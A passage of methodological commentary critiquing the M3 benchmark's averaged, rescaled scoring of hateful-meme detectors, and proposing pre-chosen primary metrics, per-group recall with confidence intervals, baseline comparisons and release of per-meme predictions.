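Combining the measures into one score doesn't remove the problem. M3 rescales its measures to a range from 0 to 1 and averages them across the three tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B comes first with 87.6 out of 100, although it scored 1.5 out of 100 on one measure of the reasons it gave. The rescaling must therefore be relative to the other models tested, so adding or removing one model could change every model's overall score. The average also gives a well-worded reason the same weight as detecting the hate at all, and few moderators would agree with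 that.

A better approach is to choose one main score before testing and use the others to explain it. For a platform that removes hateful memes, the main score could be the share of hateful memes missed when the detector wrongly flags, say, 5% of harmless ones. A researcher studying propaganda would choose a different score. Models are then ranked by the main score alone, and nobody can pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

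Below the main score, a good report would give recall for each group and attack type, with the number of memes and a confidence interval. It would list labels with only a dozen examples as counts and leave them out of the ranking. It would compare every score with that of a trivial system on the same memes, since 0.86 is a much smaller improvement over 0.77 than over 0.50. If the task has steps, the report would give the end-to-end result first and then the result for each step. Someone would also check a random sample of correct verdicts, and the report would give the share that rested on a misreading.

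Most of this takes very little work once the labels exist. Researchers who don't want to publish a long table can release the model's prediction for every test meme, so that others can calculate whichever score they need.
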